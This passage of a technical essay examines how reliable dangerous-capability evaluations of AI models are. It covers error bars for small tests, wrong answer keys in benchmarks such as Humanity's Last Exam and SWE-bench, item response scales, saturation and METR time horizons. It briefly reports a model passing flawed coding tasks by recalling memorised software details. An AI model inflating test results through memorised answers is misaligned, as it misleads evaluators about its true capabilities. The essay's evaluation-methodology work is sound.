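Error bars are harder to get right when questions come in groups. In simulations with five questions per group, Miller's clustered standard error did not correct the normal interval's coverage on small tests, because a handful of groups is too few to estimate how strongly questions within a group are correlated. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every test size. A designer with six scenarios of five questions each should treat the test as having roughly six items rather than 30.

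### When the model never succeeds

Kaur's figure of 299 trials comes from the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the upper limit on the success rate of a model that fails all n trials. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Result | Upper limit, exact | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
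| 0 of 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

The last row is Kaur's example, based on the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A model that gives harmful replies 0.1% of the time would still have a 59% chance of giving none on that set. Kaur advises publishing the upper limit alongside the zero, which takes no extra effort and keeps readers from taking "no harmful outputs observed" to mean that the model never produces any.

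The rule shows that an agent test with ten tasks can rule out little. A model that fails all ten may still succeed on a quarter of similar tasks. The uncertainty is also large after one success. On the DNA screening test, Claude Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, and the exact 95% interval for that result runs from under 1% to about 45%. Anthropic uses bootstrap intervals for this test, but these have no width around the perfect scores on two of its criteria, because every resample contains only perfect scores.

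### The virology scores

Whether Mythos 5.1's 0.81 on the first long virology task is really above Anthropic's 0.80 mark depends on how many times the model attempted the task and how much its score varied. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) ran each of four earlier models ten times on a set of long virology tasks. If the score varied between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is a guess, ten attempts would give a standard error of 0.03, three times the 0.01 margin. It would take about 270 attempts to show at the 5% level that a model scoring 0.81 was really above the mark.

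Even that would only settle how the model does on this one task. To estimate its ability on tasks of this kind in general, we have a sample of only two. The scores of 0.81 and 0.87 average 0.84, with a standard error of 0.03. But two results are hardly enough to estimate the spread, and the usual correction for this, Student's t distribution, multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval then runs from 0.46 to beyond the maximum score of 1. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed CB-1 anyway, so no safeguard depended on the hundredth of a point. But a score of 0.79 on these tasks would have given a developer almost no grounds for clearing a model.

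The Virology Capabilities Test is much larger. The original version has 322 questions, and experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science. Anthropic uses the same figure, 0.221, as its benchmark. SecureBio released a second version in July 2026 with 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Reflection AI used only those 107. The model must select every correct statement from a list of four to ten and gets no credit for a partly correct selection. The standard error formula applies because each attempt is either right or wrong.

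| Version | Questions | Standard error at 0.58, one attempt each | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 322 | 2.8 points | ± 5.4 points |
| Second version | 279 | 3.0 points | ± 5.8 points |
| Second version, text only | 107 | 4.8 points | ± 9.4 points |

The standard error of Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 is nearly the same whichever full version of the test Anthropic used. The score is about 13 standard errors above the experts' average on the original version, so the model clearly outscored them. But if the safety threshold were 0.60, the 95% intervals for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 would all contain it.

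The same arithmetic explains most of why Opus 5 and Mythos 5 changed places when Anthropic updated the testing software. With 322 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so Opus 5's three-point lead before the update and its four-point deficit after it are both too small to show which model is better.

If the questions stayed the same, the choice of questions can't explain why each model's own score moved, so the cause must be either chance variation between attempts or the software. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, two single passes through 322 questions would typically differ by about 3.2 points by chance, which is enough to explain changes of three and four points. If each score were an average of five passes, the typical difference would be only 1.4 points, and a drop of four points would point to the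 software.

Software errors are more troublesome because confidence intervals don't include them. Reflection AI found a small example when it ran the biology tests. The instructions told models to reply with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign, some models copied the sign into their answers, and the grading program treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before grading. A tester who hadn't noticed would have reported scores that were too low, and the error bars wouldn't have revealed the mistake. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of research on this problem, lists hardware and the evaluation procedure among the reasons that results vary, and finds that testers have been uneven in adopting methods to measure such variation. Testers can check for software errors by running an old model through the new software before comparing it with a new model,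 as Anthropic did here.

### If the list is the whole domain

A developer might object that none of these intervals apply, because it chose its tasks deliberately and cares about those particular tasks. They would then not be a sample of anything, and a score on the complete list would have no sampling error.

The objection is correct about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on exactly these questions. NIST distinguishes this from generalized accuracy, which is how well the model would do on the wider set of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, V drops out of the variance, so the usual formula overstates the error. Only the variation between attempts remains, and enough reruns will remove that too. NIST analysed the results of 22 models on three public tests and found pairs that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.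 So one model can be clearly better at the questions on the test while it remains uncertain whether it is better at that kind of question.

A trigger decision nearly always concerns the second quantity. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is about helping people to make weapons, and someone who wants to make one will not ask only the 322 questions in SecureBio's file. The objection is stronger where the domain is a short list. Suppose a government controls 60 pathogens and a test covers some of them. Sampling theory then multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the length of the full list and n is the number tested. A test of ten pathogens has an error only 8% smaller than the ordinary formula gives, a test of 50 has an error 59% smaller, and a test of all 60 has none. But even a test of all 60 would leave out most of the ways a person could try to obtain each pathogen, so it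 would still only sample the methods.

A better objection is that nobody drew the questions at random. Experts write about what they know and leave out what they find tedious, so the "larger population" of questions that Miller assumes is partly fictional. The standard error is still useful, but the true uncertainty is probably larger. A developer can check this by asking a second group of experts to write, say, 50 questions from the same instructions. If a model's scores on the two sets differ by much more than expected from their standard errors, the instructions don't define a single population.

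Existing virology tests give some reason to expect this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses 350 troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio, and gives an average human score of 40%, compared with 22% on the 322-question test. Differences in scoring or in who took the tests may explain some of that gap. But sampling error on sets of this size is only a few points, so a developer who applied one set's trigger line to the other could be wrong by far more than the error bars suggest.

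## Finding wrong answer keys and correcting for them

A confidence interval shows how far a score might move if the experts had written different questions. It does not account for wrong answer keys, and difficult tests have many. An item has a label error if its answer key is wrong, or if it is too ambiguous or broken to have a right answer. Label errors move the whole interval up or down.

In the simplest case, the question writer recorded the wrong answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The writer did the algebra correctly but made an error in the final arithmetic and recorded −√2 instead of 2 − √2. Other questions have no single right answer. One in CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, asked for an energy without specifying which of two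 common conventions to use, and the answers under the two conventions differ by a factor of four.

On agent tasks, the computer environment can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. SWE-bench asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software and then tests the result. In the original version, a correct fix could fail some tests because of the operating system or Python version, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

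A grader can also mis-score answers to a sound item. PHYBench, another physics test, uses a program that compares the form of two formulas. It gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key was √6P/18, although the two are equal. Graders also accept wrong answers. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examines released tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The test files defined the checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When the researchers ran the checks, all 252 failed.

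### How far label errors move a score

Suppose a share e of the items is faulty. Let a be the model's accuracy on the sound items and g its chance of getting credit on a faulty one. Then

observed score = (1 − e)a + e·g

Subtracting a from both sides gives a bias of e(g − a). Faulty items therefore lower the score if the model is less likely to get credit on them than on sound items, and raise it if the model is more likely to.

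| Fault | Chance of credit, g | Effect on a strong model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | near 0 if the model knows the right answer | lowers it |
| Ambiguous question | depends on which reading the model picks | usually lowers it |
| Broken environment | near 0 | lowers it |
| Grader rejects valid answers | low, depending on how the model writes its answer | lowers it |
| Grader passes invalid answers | near 1 | raises it |

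The value of g differs between models. On a four-option question with a wrong key, a model that picks at random gets credit a quarter of the time, while a model that picks the correct answer gets none.

A perfect model has a = 1, so its score is 1 − e(1 − g), which is the attainable maximum. Suppose the experts behind the invented test recorded ten wrong keys out of 100, and the model never matches a wrong key. The attainable maximum is then 90. A model exactly at the 80% line scores about 72, and any score of 72 or below rules a model out. The test therefore rules this model out 54% of the time, compared with 3% if all the keys were right. Wrong keys also make it harder to rule models in, since a model with a true ability of 90% reaches the required score of 87 less than 2% of the time, down from 88%.

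Adding questions of the same quality makes the problem worse. With 300 items, 30 of them wrongly keyed, the test clears the model at the safety threshold about 96% of the time. With 1,000 items and the same share of wrong keys, it does so almost every time, because the interval narrows around 72%, which is not the model's true score.

A developer who knows e and g can undo the bias by calculating a = (observed − e·g)/(1 − e). Moving the trigger line instead has the same effect. In the example, the line moves from 80 to 72, and the highest score that rules a model out falls from 72 to 65. The correction depends on g as well as e, so an observed score of 72 corresponds to an ability of 80% if g is zero but 77% if g is a quarter.

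Wrong answer keys matter less when the threshold is based on the scores of humans who took the same test. If a tenth of the keys are wrong and nobody gives the wrong answers they contain, the experts' score and the model's score both fall by a tenth, and their order stays the same. Anthropic's threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test has this protection because it is the experts' average score, 0.221, but its 0.80 threshold for long virology tasks does not.

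The grader in Anthropic's DNA screening test may wrongly accept some approaches and wrongly reject others, and these errors need not cancel out. Even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires a model to meet all five criteria in all ten cases. If the grader wrongly rejects an approach in just one case, a model that relies on that approach can't reach the level, however capable it is. If each case had a one-in-ten chance of such an error, the chance of at least one error across the ten cases would be 65%. Falling short of the level is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

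### How common label errors are

Researchers could long ignore label errors because models made far more mistakes than the people who wrote the keys. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) summarise how this changed in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. In 2020, researchers who corrected CoNLL-2003, a standard language test, found about as many errors in its keys as the best models were making. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues showed that label errors could change the ranking of models on widely used tests. Experts later re-annotated MMLU, a broad academic exam, which also changed models' measured performance.

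In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined samples from fifteen older tests that strong models had nearly mastered. They checked every sampled question that at least one of several models got wrong. Excluding one test about photographs, the samples contained 3,062 questions. They discarded 310 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise defective, and corrected the answer keys for 26. Discards ranged from none of 200 questions on two tests to 86 of 250 on another. The researchers called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks" because a model could now get a perfect score.

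On most of the fifteen tests, label errors explained more than half of the models' failures. The cleaned tests showed that a model scoring 95% on such a test may still make real mistakes. For example, most models still failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", which asked whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee.

Those tests are mostly easy, and many of the questions came from crowd workers or schoolbooks. Even when experts write the questions, the way developers select hard ones can raise the share of wrong keys. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam accepted an exact-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong, so this rule lets in questions with wrong keys along with hard ones. If 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and the rule accepts all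 of these but only 20% of the others, about 21% of the accepted questions will have wrong keys.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that human reviewers did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18% when several reviewers considered each question, and 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count a question as disputed. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

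In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. These counts overstate the effect on scores, because some revisions changed only the written explanation that accompanies an answer. Model scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a changed wording or key. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the text questions with such changes, and from 33% to 43% on the full text set. A 38-point gain on those questions produced a 10-point gain overall, so they must make up about 26% of the text set. The other models' results imply shares between 24% and 29%.

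The 14% also directly measures g for GPT-5.2. The model must have scored about 40% on the questions that Zhai and colleagues left unchanged, so the repaired questions were easier for it than the rest. The admission rule would produce this difference, since an easy question could get in only if something was wrong with it. However, the unchanged questions include the unsettled ones, some of which are probably faulty. The team also used models to suggest repairs, so some new keys may have shifted towards the models' answers, even though experts made the final decisions.

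Errors in coding tests bear more directly on trigger decisions, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework. To measure this skill reliably, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. About eighteen months later, at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks from the 500 that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They judged 59% of the 138 so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In more than a third of the 138, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for extra features that were not in the description.

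The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the set. If models always failed them, they could score at most 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. A reader unaware of the flaws would have seen much more room for improvement than there was.

### What a high score reveals about the keys

A developer can use the best score so far to check an estimate of e. Since a cannot exceed 1,

e ≤ (1 − observed)/(1 − g)

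GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that about 8% of them may be invalid. But LabIndex reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.1% by June 2026. If the model never matched the key on an invalid question, at most 5.9% of the questions could be invalid. If 8% are invalid, the model must have been marked correct on at least a quarter of those. That could happen if some of the invalid questions are merely ambiguous and have a guessable key, or if the model has seen the answers.

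SWE-Bench Pro is a clearer example. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. If g were zero, models would fail every broken task and could score at most 70%. The best model had reached 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete fixes, the problem human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

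Memory can raise g too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a later version of the software, including a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not. A model that has memorised solutions can therefore outscore a more capable model on faulty items, and a correction that uses the same g for both would understate the more capable model's ability relative to the other's.

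### Auditing only the items that models fail

The most dramatic results come from physics, where Ansari and colleagues re-graded six tests with experts in the relevant subfields. They attributed 194 of 308 apparent model errors (63%) to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model itself. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score on CritPt was 32.3%, but it scored 87.5% on the questions that the experts kept.

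Most of the rise on CritPt came before any questions were corrected. With the original wording, the model scored 82.6% against answers the reviewers worked out themselves. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers could not check individual judgements, but they attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Their protocol allowed them to use AI tools, so their answers may instead have been biased towards the model's. A separate result makes this somewhat less likely. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version under a different judge.

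The 63% is not the share of physics questions that are faulty. On four of the six tests, the experts looked only at questions GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Other audits made similar choices, as the table shows. (CMT-Benchmark consists of 50 questions in condensed matter theory.)

| Test | Audit | Items checked | Faulty among those checked | Share of whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500, often failed by o3 | 59% | at least 16% |
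| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | 70% or 87%, depending on the reviewers | at least 27% or 34% |
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | Ansari and colleagues | 98 of 202, failed by GPT-5.6-Sol | 88% | at least 43% |
| CritPt | Ansari and colleagues | 56 of 70, limited by available experts | 38% | at least 30% |
| CMT-Benchmark | Ansari and colleagues | all 50 | 60% | 60% |

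Checking only the items a model fails saves expert time, but it can make the answer key's error rate look too high or too low. Suppose 20 of the invented test's 100 items are faulty. A model gets 56 of the 80 sound items right and matches the key on 5 of the faulty ones, so it fails 39 items. Auditors check those 39 and find 15 faulty ones. They might report that 38% of the items they checked were faulty, which is nearly twice the test's true rate of 20%. Or they might report 15 faulty items in 100, which is too low because they never checked the 5 faulty items the model "passed".

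The corrected score is also slightly too high. If the auditors drop the 15 faulty items they found, the model has 61 right out of 85, or 72%, whereas its accuracy on the sound items is 70%. The bias would be much larger on a test whose grader often passes invalid work, because an audit of failures never finds those items. Such an audit also favours the model whose failures were checked. Faulty items on which that model matched the key stay in the test, and other models lose marks on them. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 were level at 47% before the audit, and afterwards GPT-5.6-Sol led by 79% to 76%. Since the auditors had looked only at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, that small lead is weak evidence that it is the better model.

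Auditors can keep most of the savings by checking all the failures and a random sample of the passes. The error rate is then

e = (share failed × fault rate among failures) + (share passed × fault rate among passes)

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) applies the same idea to an automatic auditor that flags solutions that reached a right answer by a shortcut. Experts checked samples of both the flagged and the unflagged solutions. The auditor had missed many shortcuts, so the estimated shortcut rate in chemistry for the three strongest models rose from about 21% to about 38%.

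The sample of passes can't be tiny. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 items, and the auditors check 20 of those passes and find one fault. This suggests three or four faults among all 70, but the 95% interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so there could be as many as 17.

### Comparing scores on different questions

Scores before and after an audit often come from different sets of questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of the 116 that remained. Its number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The score rose because Ansari and colleagues removed 86 questions they judged faulty, which the model had nearly always failed. The higher score is the better estimate if those questions were faulty, but the score would have risen in the same way if the reviewers had wrongly rejected hard but sound questions.

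Repairing questions instead of removing them reduces this problem. On CMT-Benchmark, the experts repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% on almost the same set. A repair can still change a question's difficulty, for example by stating an assumption that a solver would otherwise have to work out.

When some questions are missing, a reader can calculate how much they could have changed the score at most. The corrected CritPt score covers 54 of the original 70 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol would have scored 67.5% on the full set if it had failed all 16 of the others, and 90.4% if it had solved them all. Even the lower figure is more than double the published 32.3%, so the choice of questions can't explain the rise. If the score had instead risen from 60% to 75%, the missing questions could have explained the rise, because failing all 16 would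 have brought the score down to 58%.

### Running an audit

A developer that wants to know the error rate of its own test can proceed as follows:

1. Draw the items at random from the whole test, without regard to which ones models fail.
2. Give each item to an expert who did not write it, and have the expert solve it without seeing the key or any model's answer.
3. Send every mismatch to further experts and give the author a chance to reply. Decide in advance how many of them must agree before a key changes.
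4. Test the grader separately, with correct answers in several forms and with answers known to be wrong.
5. Record the type of each fault, and report the error rate with a confidence interval.

The second step is slow, and auditors often take shortcuts. For four of the six physics tests, the reviewers saw the reference solution, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, any of which could have influenced them. Engineers on the SWE-Bench Pro audit formed their own judgement before they saw the automated analysis, although they had the reference solution. Solving an item blind takes longer than checking a solution, but a reviewer who only checks can easily accept a plausible wrong one. Blind solving can still miss errors, since the solver may misread an ambiguous question in the same way as its author.

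The third step protects good items from reviewers' mistakes, since reviewers can disagree even about careful work. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers independently review suspicious items in a test of word meanings, and settled each item by a two-out-of-three rule. The researchers changed 211 keys, removed 56 items and released every reviewer's choices so others can check the decisions.

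AI agents can reduce the work in the fourth step. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents wrote new inputs for programming problems and exposed 589 buggy submissions that the official tests had accepted. Running the programs on these inputs proved the faults, so the findings didn't depend on the agents' judgment. Models can also help find faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues found that models' reported confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after experts repaired a faulty question, which suggests that unusually low confidence is a reason to recheck an item. A developer can use such signals to choose extra items to check, but should keep those items out of the random sample.

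Suppose the auditors draw 60 items from a bank of several hundred and find six faulty. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 5% to 20%. If g is zero, the maximum attainable score is between about 80% and 95%. An observed score of 72% could then correspond to a true ability between 76% and 90%, before allowing for sampling error in the score. The audit shows that the raw score is too low, but not whether the model's true ability is above the 80% threshold.

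Measuring a 10% error rate to within three points would take about 380 items, so a developer with a 100-item test should audit every item and repair or drop the faulty ones instead of estimating e and applying the formula. Dropping ten of the 100 items widens the confidence interval by only about 5%, whereas leaving them in moves the score of a model at the threshold by eight points. The formula is more useful for someone outside the company who can see the published score and error rate but not the questions.

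The developer should finish the corrections before it tests the new model, because people who look for faults after seeing a score will tend to find the ones that move it in the direction they want. The developer should also re-grade the human experts and earlier models with the corrected keys. If a trigger line is based on experts' scores under the old keys but the new model is graded with the corrected ones, the model will look more capable relative to the experts than it is.

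## What a score near the maximum can and cannot show

Correcting every answer key does not remove the ceiling effect. A model that scores 95 on the invented test and one that scores 99 look almost equally capable, although the first makes five times as many mistakes and might do far worse on harder questions. We need a scale of ability that doesn't stop at 100% to see how much information a test loses near the top.

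### Ability and difficulty

Exam designers get such a scale from an item response model, a formula that gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. In its simplest version, the chance of solving an item depends only on the difference between the two:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% when the model's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, 95% at three units and 99.3% at five. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius temperatures.

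The precision of a test follows from the number of correct answers. The expected number is ΣP, the sum of the chances over all the items, and its variance is ΣP(1 − P). The slope of the curve also happens to be P(1 − P), so the expected number rises by about ΣP(1 − P) for each unit of ability. Dividing the typical error in the number correct by this rate converts it into an error in ability:

standard error of ability = √(ΣP(1 − P)) / ΣP(1 − P) = 1/√(ΣP(1 − P))

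An item contributes most when the model has an even chance of solving it, because P(1 − P) then reaches its maximum of 0.25. An item that the model is almost certain to solve contributes almost nothing. If all 100 items have difficulty 0, the results are:

| Ability | Expected score | Standard error of ability | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 73 | 0.23 | under 0.1% |
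| 2 | 88 | 0.31 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 95 | 0.47 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 98 | 0.75 | 16% |
| 5 | 99 | 1.2 | 51% |

Models with abilities of 3 and 5 differ by only four points on this test, but they would score about 12 and 50 on 100 items of difficulty 5. The standard error of 1.2 at ability 5 understates the uncertainty, because a model of that ability answers every item correctly about half the time, and a perfect score is consistent with any ability above about 3.5.

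On this test, the 80% trigger line corresponds to an ability of about 1.4, where the standard error is 0.25. The ceiling is therefore not a serious problem for a developer who only wants to know whether a model has passed that line. It becomes a problem if the dangerous level of ability is well above the difficulty of the questions, or if the developer wants to know how far a model is past the line.

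Wrong keys make high-scoring models even harder to tell apart. If five of the 100 keys are wrong and neither model matches them, the expected scores for abilities 3 and 5 fall to 90.5 and 94.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 4.1 points to 3.9. Not knowing how many keys are wrong is a much bigger problem. A score of 94 implies an ability of 4.5 if five keys are wrong, 3.4 if three are, and 2.8 if none are. If six are wrong, 94 is the highest attainable score, so it puts no upper limit on the model's ability.

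A developer could make up for the lost precision with more questions of the same difficulty. About 3,760 of them would measure ability 5 as precisely as 100 measure ability 0. But a model of ability 5 fails only one such question in 150, so even a tiny share of wrong answer keys would account for more of its lost marks than the limits of its ability. Careless slips would have the same effect, and Vendrow and colleagues found that strong models still make some on easy questions.

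### Ruling out is easier than ruling in

Suppose biologists decide that the danger really begins at ability 4, far above the difficulty of these 100 questions. A model exactly at that threshold scores 95 or less only 3.5% of the time, so such a score is evidence at the 5% level that a model is below the threshold. A model of ability 2 scores 95 or less more than 99% of the time, and a model of ability 3 does so about half the time. Even a perfect score can't establish at the 5% level that a model is above the threshold, because a model exactly at the threshold gets one 16% of the time.

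A near-perfect score shows only that a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest items. Estimating by how much requires applying the formula far outside the range of the data, where success on easier questions may not predict success on harder ones as the formula assumes. A pocket calculator, for example, adds without error but cannot prove theorems.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, was a poor guide to its performance on new flaws. The model scored 100% on the original test but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on a technology company's blog. Some of that drop may come from memory instead of greater difficulty, since the model could have seen discussions of the older flaws during training.

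A cut-off set too high can clear a model that has reached the threshold. If five answer keys on a 100-item test are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95. A rule that treats scores of 95 or lower as below the threshold would clear that model, along with every other model that doesn't match the wrong keys. A score of 60 is much safer evidence that a model is below the threshold, because a few wrong keys and some careless mistakes can't explain a shortfall of nearly 40 points from what a model at the threshold would get.

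A model may need a bigger computing budget to do its best work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that success on its cybersecurity tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time it doubled the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A low score at that budget is little evidence of what an attacker could do with the model by spending $1,000.

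A high score is more useful when the items are as hard as the dangerous activity. If the invented test's items had difficulty 4 and the threshold were also at ability 4, a model at the threshold would score about 50. A score of 95 would then show beyond reasonable doubt that a model was past the threshold. It would show only roughly how far past, but a developer choosing between two levels of safeguards may not need a more precise estimate.

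### What "saturated" means

People call a test saturated when a model reaches the highest attainable score, when models exceed the human reference score, or when the best models' scores are close together. These events have different consequences for deciding whether a model has reached a safety threshold.

Every model got the top score on two of the criteria in Anthropic's DNA screening test. Those criteria can no longer distinguish these models from one another, but they could still show that a weaker model falls short.

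A human reference score is useful for deciding what counts as dangerous, but a test can be just as precise above that score as below it. By the item response formula, a test is most precise around 50%, so the Virology Capabilities Test measures Claude Mythos 5.1, at 58%, more precisely than it measures the human experts, at 22%.

Similar scores among the top models are harder to interpret. The five best models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test all score about 60%. They may be equally able, or they may have solved every correctly keyed item that current models can solve. A tester can check by comparing the models' item-by-item results. If all five fail the same questions, those questions are probably faulty or far too hard. If they fail different ones, the test still has usable items above their level.

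In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They call it stagnated if those scores are indistinguishable but still far below that ceiling. Their definition of saturation doesn't depend on human-level performance. A stagnated test can become useful again when a new kind of model appears. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example in their slides on the paper.

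To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a test, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the five models' scores are too close to tell apart. The researchers applied it to 60 widely used text-based tests. They found high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) on 29 of them, and 14 of those 29 had very high saturation (at least 0.9).

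The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop a few very large tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of items, so a 100-item test counts as having ten. If the best model on such a test scores 80% and the fifth best 69%, the index is 0.72, which is high. With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.04, which is low. When they tried the ordinary formula, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category out of five, but the ranking of the tests changed little, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

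The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test where scores are near the maximum from one where they have stalled well below it. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would get an index above 0.99 even though the best model gets 39% of the questions wrong.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features that go with saturation:

| Feature | What they found | Reason for caution |
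|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of tests up to two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five | the trend was not statistically significant by itself |
| Number of items | larger tests were less saturated | the index falls automatically as the standard error shrinks |
| Expert authorship | less saturation than crowdsourced tests of similar age | crowdsourced tests are older on average |
| Secret questions | no clear difference | only 4 of the 60 tests were private |
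| Open-ended answers | no clear difference from multiple choice | |
| Questions built from templates | no clear difference | only 14 tests used them |
| Several languages | less saturation, mostly explained by age | these tests were 16 months younger on average |

In the combined analysis of the features, age and number of items had the most consistent effects. The result on secrecy is the most relevant to someone designing a dangerous-capability test, but it is also among the weakest because it rests on only four private tests. Keeping a test private helps prevent models from memorising the answers, but they can still become good enough to solve the questions.

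Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of tests in regulations may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update the lists as quickly as the tests lose their value. They consider saturation worst on a test with known flaws, where it can create false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

### METR runs short of hard tasks

METR measures a model's software ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is close to an item response model that uses the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty, and it has the same weakness near the ceiling.

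On METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours in March, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, as expected when a suite has many tasks the model can do and few it can't. Cotra, who works at METR, says testers have often guessed the human times for the longest tasks instead of measuring them. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, called for more tasks of between 16 hours and five days.

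New tasks can also change the estimates for old models. When METR (2026) changed its suite and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A developer that sets a threshold in hours therefore has to specify the suite and recalculate the threshold when the suite changes.

By June, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were not enough to find an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, though METR had chosen them to find one quickly (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. These failures were not enough to establish a limit, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

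METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic, and said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. The judgement seems reasonable, though a trend can't rule out a sudden jump in capability.

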